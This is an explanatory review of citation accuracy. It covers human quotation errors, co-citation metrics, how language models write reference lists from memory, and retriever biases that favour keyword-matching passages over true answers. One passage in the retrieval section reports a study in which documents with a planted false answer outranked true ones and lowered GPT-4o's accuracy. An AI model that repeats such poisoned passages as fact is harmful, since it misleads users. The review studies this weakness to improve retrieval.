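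They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. Major errors occur in 8.0% of quotations (6.4% to 10.0%). There is no universal definition, but a major error usually means that the statement seriously misrepresents the source and does not agree with it at all. In one example, authors claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor error does not undermine the main claim, as when authors wrote "42 patients" but the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

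The major-error rate is the more useful of the two for comparison with language models. The total also includes secondary quotations, in which authors cite a review for another paper's finding, and the review can still support the sentence that cites it. Neither rate captures citation bias. An author who accurately described the four favoured papers on beta amyloid and left out the other six would have made no error by either measure.

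The studies vary so widely that Baethge and Jergas estimate a new one of the same kind could find a major-error rate anywhere from 2% to 26%. Some of the variation comes from how researchers count. Twenty-two studies reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations at about 1.56 per reference. The major-error rate was 6.1% in those studies and 10.5% in the others, which suggests that 8.0% may be too low.

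Their earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4% and major errors at 11.9%. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new counting method to the 28 studies in that analysis, the total fell to 17.0%. They also found no trend in error rates across four decades of publications, so the lower figures in 2025 do not mean that authors have become more careful.

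## Reference lists that models write from memory

When authors copy references, or repeat a standard claim with its usual sources, the same papers keep appearing together in reference lists. Information scientists have counted these pairings since the 1970s to identify related papers. Language models learn from texts that contain these lists, and this may affect the references they write from memory.

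### What co-citation measures

Two papers have a co-citation when a later paper cites both. Small (1973), in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*, proposed counting these later papers to measure how closely the two earlier ones are related. If A is the set of papers that cite paper a, and B is the set that cite paper b, then

co-citation count = n(A∩B),

which is the number of papers in both sets. Small also defined a relative version,

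relative co-citation = n(A∩B) ÷ n(A∪B),

which divides the count by the number of papers that cite at least one of the two. Without this adjustment, two famous papers could look closely related merely because each has thousands of citations.

Suppose one study finds that ibuprofen weakens aspirin's effect, another finds no such effect, and a third paper describes a method for measuring how platelets clump. Five later papers cite them as follows.

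| Later paper | Original study | Contradicting study | Method paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cites | Cites | Cites |
| 2 | Cites | Cites | – |
| 3 | Cites | Cites | Cites |
| 4 | Cites | – | Cites |
| 5 | – | Cites | – |

Three papers cite both the original study and the contradicting one, and all five cite at least one of them, so their relative co-citation is 3/5, or 0.6. The original study and the method paper also have a co-citation count of three, but only four papers cite at least one of them, so their relative co-citation is 3/4, or 0.75.

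An older measure, bibliographic coupling, counts the references that two papers share. Kessler (1963), in *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers*, used it to sort many papers into groups automatically. In the table, later papers 1 and 3 share three references, while 1 and 2 share two. These numbers never change, because a published paper's reference list is fixed. But the co-citation count of the two ibuprofen studies will rise if a sixth paper cites both. *Mapping the Structure of Science*, a chapter of Eugene Garfield's book on citation indexing, gives this difference as the reason for using co-citation to study how research areas change.

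Both measures treat a reference list as a single unit. In 2009, Bela Gipp and Joeran Beel proposed giving more weight to citations that appear close together in the text. If later paper 1 cites the two conflicting studies in one sentence and the method paper several pages afterwards, their measure would rate the conflicting studies as more closely related to each other than to the method paper.

That is a sensible result for a measure of relatedness, but it shows why co-citation is not evidence of support. The count records that authors saw a connection between two papers, but not what the connection was. According to *Research Fronts 2014* (2014), a report on active research areas, Small thought that co-citation patterns reflect "the association or co-occurrence of ideas". Authors who discuss a disputed claim have good reason to cite a study on each side, and each time they do, the co-citation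 count for those two studies rises.

An ordinary reference list mixes work that its authors rely on with work that they dispute or try to outperform. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a language model to classify about 64,000 citing sentences from 1,746 papers on natural language processing. The classifier labelled 19% of human citations as contrasting, 21% as supporting, and the rest as mere mentions. A contrasting citation may only name an older method that the new one outperforms, so refutations make up far less than 19%.

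Authors can also cite two papers together that have little to do with each other. *Mapping the Structure of Science* describes an early project that analysed 1,832 highly cited documents in the natural sciences. Only 1.2% of the 1.7 million possible pairs had any co-citations, so a link between two documents was informative. But in biomedicine, 29 of the 31 documents with the most co-citations were about laboratory methods. They linked specialties that shared little except techniques, and the specialties separated only after the researchers removed all the methods papers.

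A low count can mislead too. In the beta amyloid literature, the six critical papers addressed the same question as the four favoured ones, but hardly anyone cited them. Someone mapping that field by co-citation could easily have missed the evidence against the claim.

### GPT-4o's lists compared with human lists

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, tested whether a computer could tell a model's reference lists from human ones. They started with 10,000 published papers from many fields and the roughly 275,000 references those papers cite. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of the 10,000 papers. The model had no search tool and had to suggest as many references as the original paper contained.

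Mobini and colleagues then discarded every suggestion they could not match to a record in a large publication database. They shortened the human lists to the same length by removing references at random, which left 9,218 focal papers with one list of each kind. They also made a random list for each focal paper by shuffling the human references among papers in the same field. A medical paper, for example, kept its number of references but received them from other medical papers.

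Mobini and colleagues turned each list into a graph in which the points are the focal paper and its references, and a line joins two papers if one cites the other. They counted the lines in each graph and calculated several measures of how the lines are arranged. One of these, the clustering coefficient, measures how often two papers linked to the same third paper are also linked to each other. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell two kinds of graph apart using only these measures.

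They repeated the test with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A separate OpenAI model turned each reference's title into 3,072 numbers, and the classifier received the sum of these embeddings across the whole reference list. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 in every comparison.

| Lists compared | Accuracy from structure | Accuracy from title embeddings |
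|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Human and random | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and random | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Using structure alone, a classifier distinguished GPT-4o's lists from human ones with an accuracy of 0.61. With thousands of graphs, that is too high to be luck, but it is of little use for identifying a model's bibliography. Graph neural networks, which are more powerful classifiers that can use the whole pattern of links, did no better on structure alone, with accuracies of 0.52 to 0.58. They reached 0.93 to 0.94 when they were also given title embeddings.

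The wording of the titles therefore reveals which lists a model wrote. When Mobini and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random numbers, accuracy fell to chance, so the classifiers were using information in the titles rather than benefiting from the large number of inputs. A random forest that used title embeddings also distinguished the lists of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from human ones, with an accuracy of about 0.77. One trained on GPT-4o's lists still reached about 0.72 on Claude's.

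Mobini and colleagues don't establish which features of the titles matter. A classifier might detect that the model's references stray from the focal paper's subject, or that they include more textbooks or more papers with short titles. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model's references are less relevant.

The similarity in structure also has more than one possible explanation. Papers on the same subject tend to cite one another, so any list of real papers on the right subject will produce a well-connected graph. The random lists are a weak baseline, because a shuffled list for a paper on knee surgery might contain papers on malaria and diabetes. Mobini and colleagues obtained similar results when they shuffled within 292 narrower subfields, but even a subfield covers many unrelated subjects. Some references appear in both the human list and GPT-4o's, which makes the two graphs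 more alike.

About 6% of GPT-4o's suggestions were papers published after the focal paper, so it was not simply reproducing the real bibliographies. The focal paper could hardly have cited these later papers, but they may well be about the same subject.

A line in these graphs represents a direct citation, whereas a line in a co-citation network means that other papers cite the two together. Suppose that two papers on aspirin never cite each other but appear together in 500 bibliographies. Small's method would link them strongly, while Mobini and colleagues' method would link each to the focal paper but not to each other. In Mobini's graphs, a new paper that cites an old one is linked to it immediately, even if nobody has yet cited the two together.

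The graphs can still offer indirect evidence about co-citation, since Small found that co-citation patterns generally agree with patterns of direct citation. A more direct test would count how many other bibliographies contain both papers in each pair that GPT-4o lists together. If those counts were higher than for pairs in human lists, even among equally famous papers on the same subject, that would suggest the model relies on familiar pairings more than people do. Mobini and colleagues did not make this comparison.

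### The pull towards famous papers

GPT-4o's references differ from human ones most clearly in how often they are cited. Algaba, Holst and colleagues collected the lists that Mobini and colleagues later turned into graphs for *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025). In those lists, about 90% of GPT-4o's references to real papers were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the rate for human references.

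Discarding references that don't exist could explain part of this gap, but not all of it. If GPT-4o drew on the same mix of famous and obscure papers as a human author but got the details right only for the famous ones, its surviving references would look unusually popular. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared the model's existing references for each focal paper with an equal number of the most cited papers in the human list. If 12 of the model's references existed, for example, they compared them with the top 12 human ones. The model's references still had a higher median citation count.

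The citation gap remains among references published in the same year, so the age of the references doesn't explain it either. The journal articles GPT-4o suggested were about as highly cited as the books in the human lists, so the gap isn't only due to GPT-4o suggesting more books than human authors cite, though books tend to collect many citations.

Liu and colleagues found a similar tendency in a task closer to ordinary writing. They removed citing sentences from 1,746 NLP papers and asked six models to fill each gap with a new sentence and the same number of references. Each model saw the neighbouring sentences, the section heading and the paper's title, venue and year. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the missing sentences.

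The papers that models chose were cited up to 4.5 times as often as those people chose for the same type of citation. The gap was widest for supporting citations. It was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two of the six models chose less-cited papers than people did.

Where the human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models wrote a supporting one between 12.5% and 31.1% of the time, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 8% of cases. A model may be citing a different paper when it makes this change, so it isn't necessarily misrepresenting anyone's work. But the change suggests that models often reproduce the subject of a passage without its argument.

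Naser (2026) reports the largest citation counts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of ten models in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and NLP. Among references that Naser confirmed as real, the median citation count ranged from 359 to about 1,132, depending on the model. The median paper in these fields has between 50 and 100 citations.

This comparison exaggerates the pull toward highly cited papers, because even human references are much more highly cited than the typical paper. Imagine a field where people have cited nine papers 50 times each and a tenth 1,000 times. The median paper has 50 citations. But the tenth paper receives 1,000 of the field's 1,450 citations, or 69%, so the median reference is to a paper with 1,000 citations. The human references in Liu and colleagues' NLP papers averaged between 322 and 670 citations, depending on their role in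 the sentence.

Naser also asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic in one prompt and for the most significant recent advances in the other, so a model that answers with famous papers is following instructions. Algaba and colleagues asked only for references "relevant to this paper" and compared the answers with what human authors cited, so their results are better evidence of a bias toward famous papers.

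### How many of the references exist

Algaba and colleagues could match only 116,939 of GPT-4o's 274,497 references (43%) to a real publication. Their matching rules were strict and probably rejected some references that described real works with small errors. The matched share was higher in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, and lower for references with recent publication dates.

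In Naser's audit, the share of references that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across fields, it ranged from 26.6% in NLP and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that models make up fewer references in fields that their training data covers well. The audit left out the largest models and reasoning models, so these rates do not describe the strongest systems.

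The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by comparing its title, authors and year with database records, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. But a model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. If references in this range count as real, the rates fall to between 9% and 24%. Many of the references counted as fabricated were therefore real papers with garbled details.

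Naser's overall failure rate of 41.7% probably understates how often models fail when they write references from memory. Naser reports failure rates of 55.0% for prompts about foundational papers and 74.1% for prompts about recent ones. An average of the two could not be lower than both, so the dataset must include something else, probably a separate task in which the models chose five papers from a list that Naser supplied. Including those papers would lower the overall failure rate. It would also mean that the median citation counts partly reflect which papers Naser put on the lists.

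Naser concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for references, because none of 3,030 answers to prompts without such a request contained a citation. But the instructions for those answers told the models not to cite any papers. The models followed this instruction, so it is unclear whether they would have cited papers without it.

One way to filter out fabricated references is to check whether several models give the same title. Titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by at least three. The supplied lists may have inflated the second figure, but the pattern makes sense because different models are unlikely to invent the same title. Even so, agreement is evidence only that a paper exists, since models that learned from much the same texts can all cite a famous paper whether or not it supports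 the sentence at hand.

### A test in which no citing paper matched

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles, authors and years of 50 publications on COVID-19 and asked which later papers cite each one. A citation database listed 638 citing records. The model returned 53, covering only 14 of the 50 publications, and none matched the records in the database.

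GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini did very different tasks, so their results don't show that GPT-4o learned the citation network well and GPT-4.1-mini learned none of it. Algaba and colleagues asked for references that a paper might cite, and any real publication passed their check. Boudourides asked for papers that cite a given publication and counted an answer only if it was on the list of papers citing that publication, so a real and highly relevant paper could still fail.

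A bibliography usually contains some well-known older works, which thousands of texts in the training data may mention, but the papers that cite an ordinary COVID-19 study are often recent and obscure. Of the two real citing papers that Boudourides names, one has an identifier from 2025 and the other seems to date from 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025, so the model could not have learned of a paper from 2026.

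GPT-4.1-mini also seems to have memorised little about the 50 publications themselves. It gave a DOI, the standard identifier for a publication, for only 12 of them, and all 12 were wrong. The zero result therefore shows that this model had not memorised the records of one set of little-known papers. This is compatible with GPT-4o producing realistic bibliographies, because a plausible list requires information about which works people usually cite on a subject, while Boudourides's task requires exact records of who cited whom.

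### Whether popularity shows association

We would expect a model that cites by association to favor famous papers, since they appear in the most reference lists. But famous papers may also be the right ones to cite. For example, the best source for the claim that ibuprofen weakens the effect of aspirin may be the study that established it, which is also likely to be the most cited study on the question.

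Algaba and colleagues found, using text embeddings, that GPT-4o's references were about as similar in content to the focal papers as the human references were, so the model was evidently not listing famous papers regardless of subject. However, this similarity measures only topical relevance. A study that finds an interaction between two drugs and a study that finds none can have almost identical titles, and their embeddings would probably be close together.

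Popularity may also affect which papers a model can recall, even if the model chooses among them by how well they support a sentence. The training data probably contains many descriptions of a famous paper's findings and perhaps only one mention of an obscure paper. The model's memory would then act like a retriever that returns mostly famous papers, so most of its references would be popular.

Human reference lists are also an imperfect standard. Scientists copy references and favour convenient results, so a model that cites different papers is not necessarily choosing worse. Correct citations can still reflect a harmful preference for popular papers, as the beta amyloid literature shows.

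GPT-4o's lists cannot show whether support or association determined which papers were listed, because the references are not attached to sentences. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models did write sentences, but the analysis covers the tone of each sentence and the popularity of the cited papers, not whether the papers support what the models wrote.

To separate these explanations, a researcher has to control both which papers the model chooses from and what information it has about them. The researcher could offer a famous paper that is on the subject but doesn't support the sentence, along with an obscure one that does, and supply the text of both so that recall no longer matters. Varying whether the model is shown each paper's popularity also helps, as in an experiment that had eleven models choose among the same 120 papers.

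## When shared words outrank the answer in retrieval

A model that searches before it answers can cite only what its retriever returns. Retrievers mainly score a passage either by counting the words it shares with the question or by comparing lists of numbers that represent the two texts. Neither score directly measures whether the passage answers the question.

### Counting shared words

The standard formula for scoring shared words is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and Hugo Zaragoza explain in *The probabilistic relevance framework* (2009). For a question q and a passage D,

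score(q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k + 1) ÷ [f(t, D) + k × (1 − b + b × L/A)],

where the sum runs over the words t in the question. Here f(t, D) is the number of times t appears in the passage, L is the length of the passage in words, and A is the average length of the passages in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. If n of the N passages in the collection contain t, a common version is

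IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5)].

The setting k, often 1.2, controls how quickly repeated words add less to the score, so a fifth "aspirin" adds less than the second. The setting b, often 0.75, controls the penalty for long passages.

Suppose someone asks, "Does ibuprofen weaken aspirin?" The collection contains the platelet page from the earlier example and an invented forum post.

- The platelet page: "In volunteers who took ibuprofen first, a daily 81 mg aspirin no longer stopped platelets from clumping."
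- The forum post: "Ibuprofen or aspirin? Many people ask whether ibuprofen can weaken aspirin."

Only the platelet page answers the question. If the collection has 10,000 passages averaging 14 words each, "ibuprofen", "weaken" and "aspirin" each appear in 100 of them, and the system ignores "does", then each of the three words has an IDF of 4.6.

The forum post has 11 words. It contains "ibuprofen" and "aspirin" twice each, and each term contributes 1.46. It contains "weaken" once, which contributes 1.10. Its score is 4.6 × (1.46 + 1.46 + 1.10) = 18.5. The platelet page has 17 words, contains "ibuprofen" and "aspirin" once each, and lacks "weaken". Its score is 4.6 × (0.92 + 0.92) = 8.5, less than half the forum post's score.

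Changing "no longer stopped" to "still stopped" would reverse the finding on the platelet page. It would also raise the page's score slightly, to 8.7, because the passage would be one word shorter.

### Comparing vectors

BM25 cannot match "weaken" with "no longer stopped". Dense retrieval can, at least in principle, because it compares embeddings, also called vectors. A language model called an encoder produces each passage's vector before any question arrives, and the system usually scores the passage against the question's vector with a dot product:

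score(q, D) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + q₃d₃ + …,

where q₁ is the first number in the question's vector, d₁ is the first number in the passage's vector, and so on.

The encoder learns which texts should have similar vectors from pairs of questions and passages. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, explain that this training raises a question's score with its matching passage and lowers its scores with others. A common way to do this is to minimise

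loss = −ln[e^(s⁺) ÷ (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻))],

where s⁺ is the question's score with its own passage and each s⁻ is its score with another passage.

What the encoder learns depends on those other passages. Often they are the passages paired with other questions in the same training batch. If the question is about ibuprofen and aspirin, the alternatives may be about volcanoes and tax law, so the encoder can find the right passage by its subject alone. It has to distinguish an answer from a mention only when the alternatives include passages on the same subject that lack the answer. Developers often add some of these harder examples, but the easy ones still reward matching by subject.

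The original version of Contriever, a widely used retriever, learned without any questions. Its developers treated segments of the same document as matching pairs and text from other documents as mismatches, so Contriever learned directly from co-occurrence.

Reducing a passage to a single vector also loses detail. The encoder processes the passage before anyone has asked a question, so the vector has to represent the whole passage, not just the sentence that will matter.

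### Short foils against buried answers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents to find out what raises a dense retriever's score. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, such as that Ubisoft published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. A template turned each fact into a question, in this case "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?" They chose facts that only one sentence in the article stated. Each test used 250 questions.

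In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer and differed in one other feature. The retrievers tended to give higher scores to documents that

- stated the answer at the beginning instead of the end
- used the same form of a name as the question
- contained only the answering sentence
- mentioned the subject of the question more often.

For the question "When was Seyhun born?", for example, a document that began with "Seyhun" outscored one that gave the same date but began with "Houshang Seyhoun".

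In a fifth test, only one of the documents contained the answer. Two retrievers from the Dragon family separated the documents most clearly, but the original Contriever tended to give the higher score to the document without the answer. We might expect this from a retriever that learned only which texts appear together.

Some of these preferences are reasonable, since a short passage that answers the question may be more useful than a long one. Fayyaz and colleagues also measured the preferences with t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. A large t-statistic shows that the difference is consistent, but the difference may still be too small to change which passages reach the model.

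The final test compared a document that combined several of the features but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. The first document, the foil, repeated the subject's name twice and then added a sentence that mentioned the subject without answering the question. For the video game, that sentence said the game had received mixed reviews. The second document contained the answering sentence, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. For the video game, these came from an article about a town in Nigeria.

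| Retriever | Pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever, original version | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever, trained on questions and passages | 0.8% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Choosing at random would have given 50%. ColBERTv2 keeps a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole passage, which may explain why it did a little better. ReasonIR-8B is a much larger model from 2025, while the others date from 2021 to 2023.

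The test is heavily weighted against the document with the answer, because eight of that document's nine sentences are about something else, while the whole foil is about the right subject. A retriever that measures topical relevance should choose the foil. The result shows that topical relevance can overwhelm support when the two conflict. Few real pages look like either document, though, and the result doesn't show how often the two conflict in ordinary searches.

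The same retrievers did much better on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. Searching about 2.7 million passages, the five single-vector retrievers trained on questions and passages found 68% to 75% of the relevant passages in their top ten results. The original Contriever found 41%.

Fayyaz and colleagues also examined 60 retrieval errors by hand. They linked 33 to long documents, 11 to literal matching, 6 to repetition and 2 to the position of the answer, and some errors had more than one label. In this small sample, the features from the experiment appeared in ordinary errors, but document length was a more common problem than shared words.

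### What the documents did to the answers

Fayyaz and colleagues tested how such rankings might affect answers by giving GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini one document at a time. Given the document that contained the answer, GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered 88.0%. The document's eight unrelated sentences had sharply lowered its retrieval score, but they seldom prevented the models from finding the answer.

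Accuracy was slightly lower with the foil than with no document. The models could answer some of the questions from training, but when given the foil they sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information.

A third kind of document did more damage. Fayyaz and colleagues made it by adding a false answer to the foil, such as a sentence naming Electronic Arts as the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*. Five of the six retrievers scored this poisoned document above the true one in every pair, and the sixth, the original Contriever, did so in 98.8% of pairs. The models' accuracy was 34% lower with the poisoned document than with no document.

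The models were instructed to answer from the document and had no other document to compare it with. A normal pipeline would supply several passages, so these results show the harm when a bad passage is the only one the model receives.

A citation to the poisoned document would still be correct, since the document states that Electronic Arts published the game, but the foil supports no answer to the question. Checking whether citations support their sentences could therefore catch a model that answers from memory and cites the foil, but not one that repeats the poisoned document.

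### Rerankers

A common reply is that the retriever only needs to produce a rough shortlist, which a reranker can then put in order. Many rerankers are cross-encoders, which process the question and the passage together and can compare their words. This gives them a better chance of detecting that a passage has the two drugs the wrong way round. Cross-encoders take too much computing to run on millions of passages, but they are practical for a hundred.

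Wu and colleagues tested nine retrievers and three rerankers on items with an opening sentence and four possible continuations. One continuation was true, and the other three each contained a small error, such as "Wireless Bill" in place of "Telegraph Bill". The retrievers chose the true continuation 25% to 33% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the rerankers chose it 39% to 48% of the time. But the task partly tests whether a model has already learned the fact, while a retriever's job is to find evidence.

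Their follow-up tests the effect of shared words more directly. GPT-4.1 rewrote the true continuations to share as few words as possible with the opening sentences, while the false ones kept their original wording. Of the items each had previously got right, one retriever still chose the true continuation 30% of the time, and one reranker 44% of the time. Some of this loss was probably due to chance, because a retriever that scores 33% on a four-way choice gets many items right by luck, and any change to the wording could turn those into errors. The reranker had fewer lucky answers to lose, but it still got more than half of the rewritten items wrong.

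Training a reranker to score passages by their value as evidence may help. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) introduces such a reranker and compares it with a standard cross-encoder on 2,728 questions that contain a misconception. The new reranker placed the passage with the correct answer higher than the cross-encoder did for 45.7% of the questions, and lower for 27.1%. All of these questions had at least one such passage among the retriever's top 100, and a reranker can't help when the retriever finds none.

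*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that reranking made little difference. The reranker compared embeddings, much as the retriever had already done, so it tended to repeat the retriever's ranking. Some settings also kept few passages, which may have left little room for improvement. The paper recommends using a reranker that relies on a different signal.

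### Rewriting the question and searching again

Another remedy is to change the query. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested several query-rewriting methods on the document pairs from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. Having a language model simply reword the question reduced the average t-statistic for the four separate biases by 54%, more than any other method did.

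On the foil pairs, however, rewording hardly helped. Across three retrievers, the document with the answer scored higher in 0% to 2.0% of pairs with the original question and 0% to 3.6% with the reworded one. Goyal and colleagues explain that rewording made the scores noisier, which lowers a t-statistic even if the underlying bias remains. The correlation between a document's score and how often it repeated the query's words more than doubled.

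HyDE worked better. With this method, a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever searches for documents similar to that passage. The document with the answer scored higher in 20.0% of the foil pairs with COCO-DR, but only 2.8% with RetroMAE and 4.0% with Contriever. The best result, 26.0%, came after the language model was trained further on the Wikipedia article behind each pair. That article contains the answer, so a system searching for an unknown answer could not use this extra training.

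HyDE also brings the model's parametric memory into the search. If the model has wrongly learned that Electronic Arts published the game, it may repeat the mistake in the passage it writes, and the search may then favour pages with the same mistake. Those pages would seem to confirm what the model wrote from memory.

A reasoning model can also search again after reading the results. This should help with foils, since GPT-4o sometimes recognised that foils lacked the information. It is less likely to help with poisoned documents, which appear to answer the question. A new search may also use the same retriever, with the same biases. Goyal and colleagues rewrote each question once, before retrieving any results, so their findings don't show how well repeated searching works.

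### What persuades the model that reads the passages

Association can also affect the model's choice among the passages it receives. An early test by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*) used contested questions such as "Is aspartame linked to cancer?" They used GPT-4 to write the questions and Google to find pages arguing for each side, then kept the passage from each page whose embedding best matched the question. The set for one of the models contained 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

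The study tested LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna, WizardLM, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all from 2023. Each model received one paragraph that argued for "yes" and one that argued for "no", and had to answer using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a bias toward the first paragraph could not affect the result.

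Paragraphs whose embeddings were more similar to the question's had higher win rates with every model except GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret because it was based on only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models. Paragraphs that shared a longer phrase with the question also had higher win rates, but the relationship was weaker.

Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs that argued for "yes". Some edits made a paragraph more relevant to the question, for example by adding keywords or an opening line stating the question it addressed. Others added signs of credibility, such as scientific references, or made the writing more technical, objective or confident. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the relevance edits raised win rates substantially, while the credibility edits had little effect or lowered them.

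Two of the relevance edits also strengthened the argument. One added a sentence that made the paragraph's answer obvious, and the other emphasised the sentences that answered the question. A model that based its answer on support would respond to these edits too. The opening line is a cleaner test because it repeats the question without adding evidence. It still raised the win rate.

The models were not necessarily wrong to ignore the marks of credibility. Claude Instant had added the scientific references on request, without any new research behind them, and the models could not look them up. A confident tone is not evidence either. The experiment shows that these models responded to relevance. Whether they overlooked better evidence is unknown, because nobody had judged which paragraph in each pair had the stronger case. The models also answered only "yes" or "no", without citing either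 paragraph.

In a later study, *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, short pieces of evidence that contradicted the models' answers from memory. Stating the same evidence in several wordings persuaded the models more often than repeating it word for word or adding details. This suggests that repeated words are not the main influence, since there is no obvious reason why a model that only counted matching words would respond this way. But the extra wordings added no evidence, so the models were still responding to something other than the strength of the evidence.

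A model was also more likely to keep its original answer, despite the evidence it was given, when its memory was stronger. Li and colleagues measured memory strength by asking each question in seven wordings and treating consistent answers as a sign of strong memory. GPT-4 kept its original answer for almost half of the items from Natural Questions, even though the evidence directly stated a different one.

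## Eleven models choosing among the same 120 papers

A model's memory and its retriever both limit which papers it can cite. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed both limits in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* by giving eleven models the same 120 papers to choose from.

The researchers used 120 real papers that study or apply knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The papers date from 2015 to 2022 and had between 50 and 500 citations each, which excludes obscure work and the field's classics. Each prompt contained 30 randomly chosen papers with their real titles and abstracts. The researchers invented a surname for each paper's author, assigned a year at random, and left out the venue and citation count. A model therefore couldn't rely on familiar names, though it might still recognise a paper from its abstract.

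All eleven models answered the same 120 prompts, which shared the topic "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning". Half the prompts were for a short review and half for a position piece, each with at most ten citations from the panel. The models rarely cited anything outside the panel (1.2% of citations for the worst model), and the researchers discarded those citations.

The result depends on the limit of ten. In a pilot without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random picking.

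### What random picking would produce

Some papers will receive more citations than others even if a model has no preferences. To find out how many more, Alemohammad and colleagues kept each model's panels and the number of papers it cited in each answer, then replaced its choices with random ones. They repeated this 150 times.

The expected result is easy to work out by hand. The 120 prompts have 3,600 places for papers, so each paper appears about 30 times. A model that picks ten papers out of 30 at random will cite a given paper in one-third of its appearances. The chance that a paper appears 30 times without receiving a citation is

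(2/3)^30 ≈ 0.000005, or five in a million.

The true figure is a little higher, because some papers appear fewer than 30 times. In any one prompt, a paper has a one in four chance of appearing and then a one in three chance of a citation, which makes one in twelve overall. The chance that it receives no citation in 120 prompts is

(11/12)^120 ≈ 0.00003, or three in 100,000.

If a model picked at random from the 120 papers, only about one run in 300 would leave any paper uncited. Varying the number of citations from prompt to prompt cannot raise these odds, as long as the model treats all papers alike. Random picking never left more than one paper uncited in 4,000 simulated runs, while the real models left between 2 and 20.

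| Model | Share of citations going to its 12 most-cited papers | Papers it never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.8% | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 28.5% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
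| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random picking | 15.6% | 0 |

Twelve papers are a tenth of the collection, so they would receive 10% of the citations if all papers were cited equally often. With random picking, the twelve most-cited papers receive 15.6%, or about 16 citations each, because some papers are picked more often by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top twelve received about 30 each, so it must have cited them most of the times they appeared.

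The choices of smaller and older models were generally closer to random, but GPT-5 mini concentrated its choices more than GPT-5 did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than Claude Opus 4.8. Copying from reference lists can also concentrate citations on a few papers, but these models had no lists to copy from.

### Agreement between vendors

The eleven models largely favoured the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated each model's preference score for a paper by taking the share of the paper's appearances in which the model cited it and subtracting the share expected from random picking. A paper cited in 24 of 30 appearances would score 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47.

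After a correction for sampling noise, the average correlation between the scores of models from the same company was 0.77 for OpenAI, 0.79 for Google and 0.83 for Anthropic. For models from different companies, the averages were 0.63 to 0.70. A single common pattern accounted for about 70% of the variation in the eleven models' scores.

The agreement also shows in individual decisions. All eleven models cited the paper in 2.5% of the 3,600 cases, and no model cited it in 19%. If each model had independently picked a third of the papers, these figures would have been about 0.0006% and 1%.

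Two random selections of ten papers from the same panel share 3.3 papers on average. Selections by different leading models shared roughly twice that many. When GPT-5 mini was run again on the same prompts, its new selections shared about seven papers with its earlier ones, so switching to another leading model changed the selection little more than running the same model twice.

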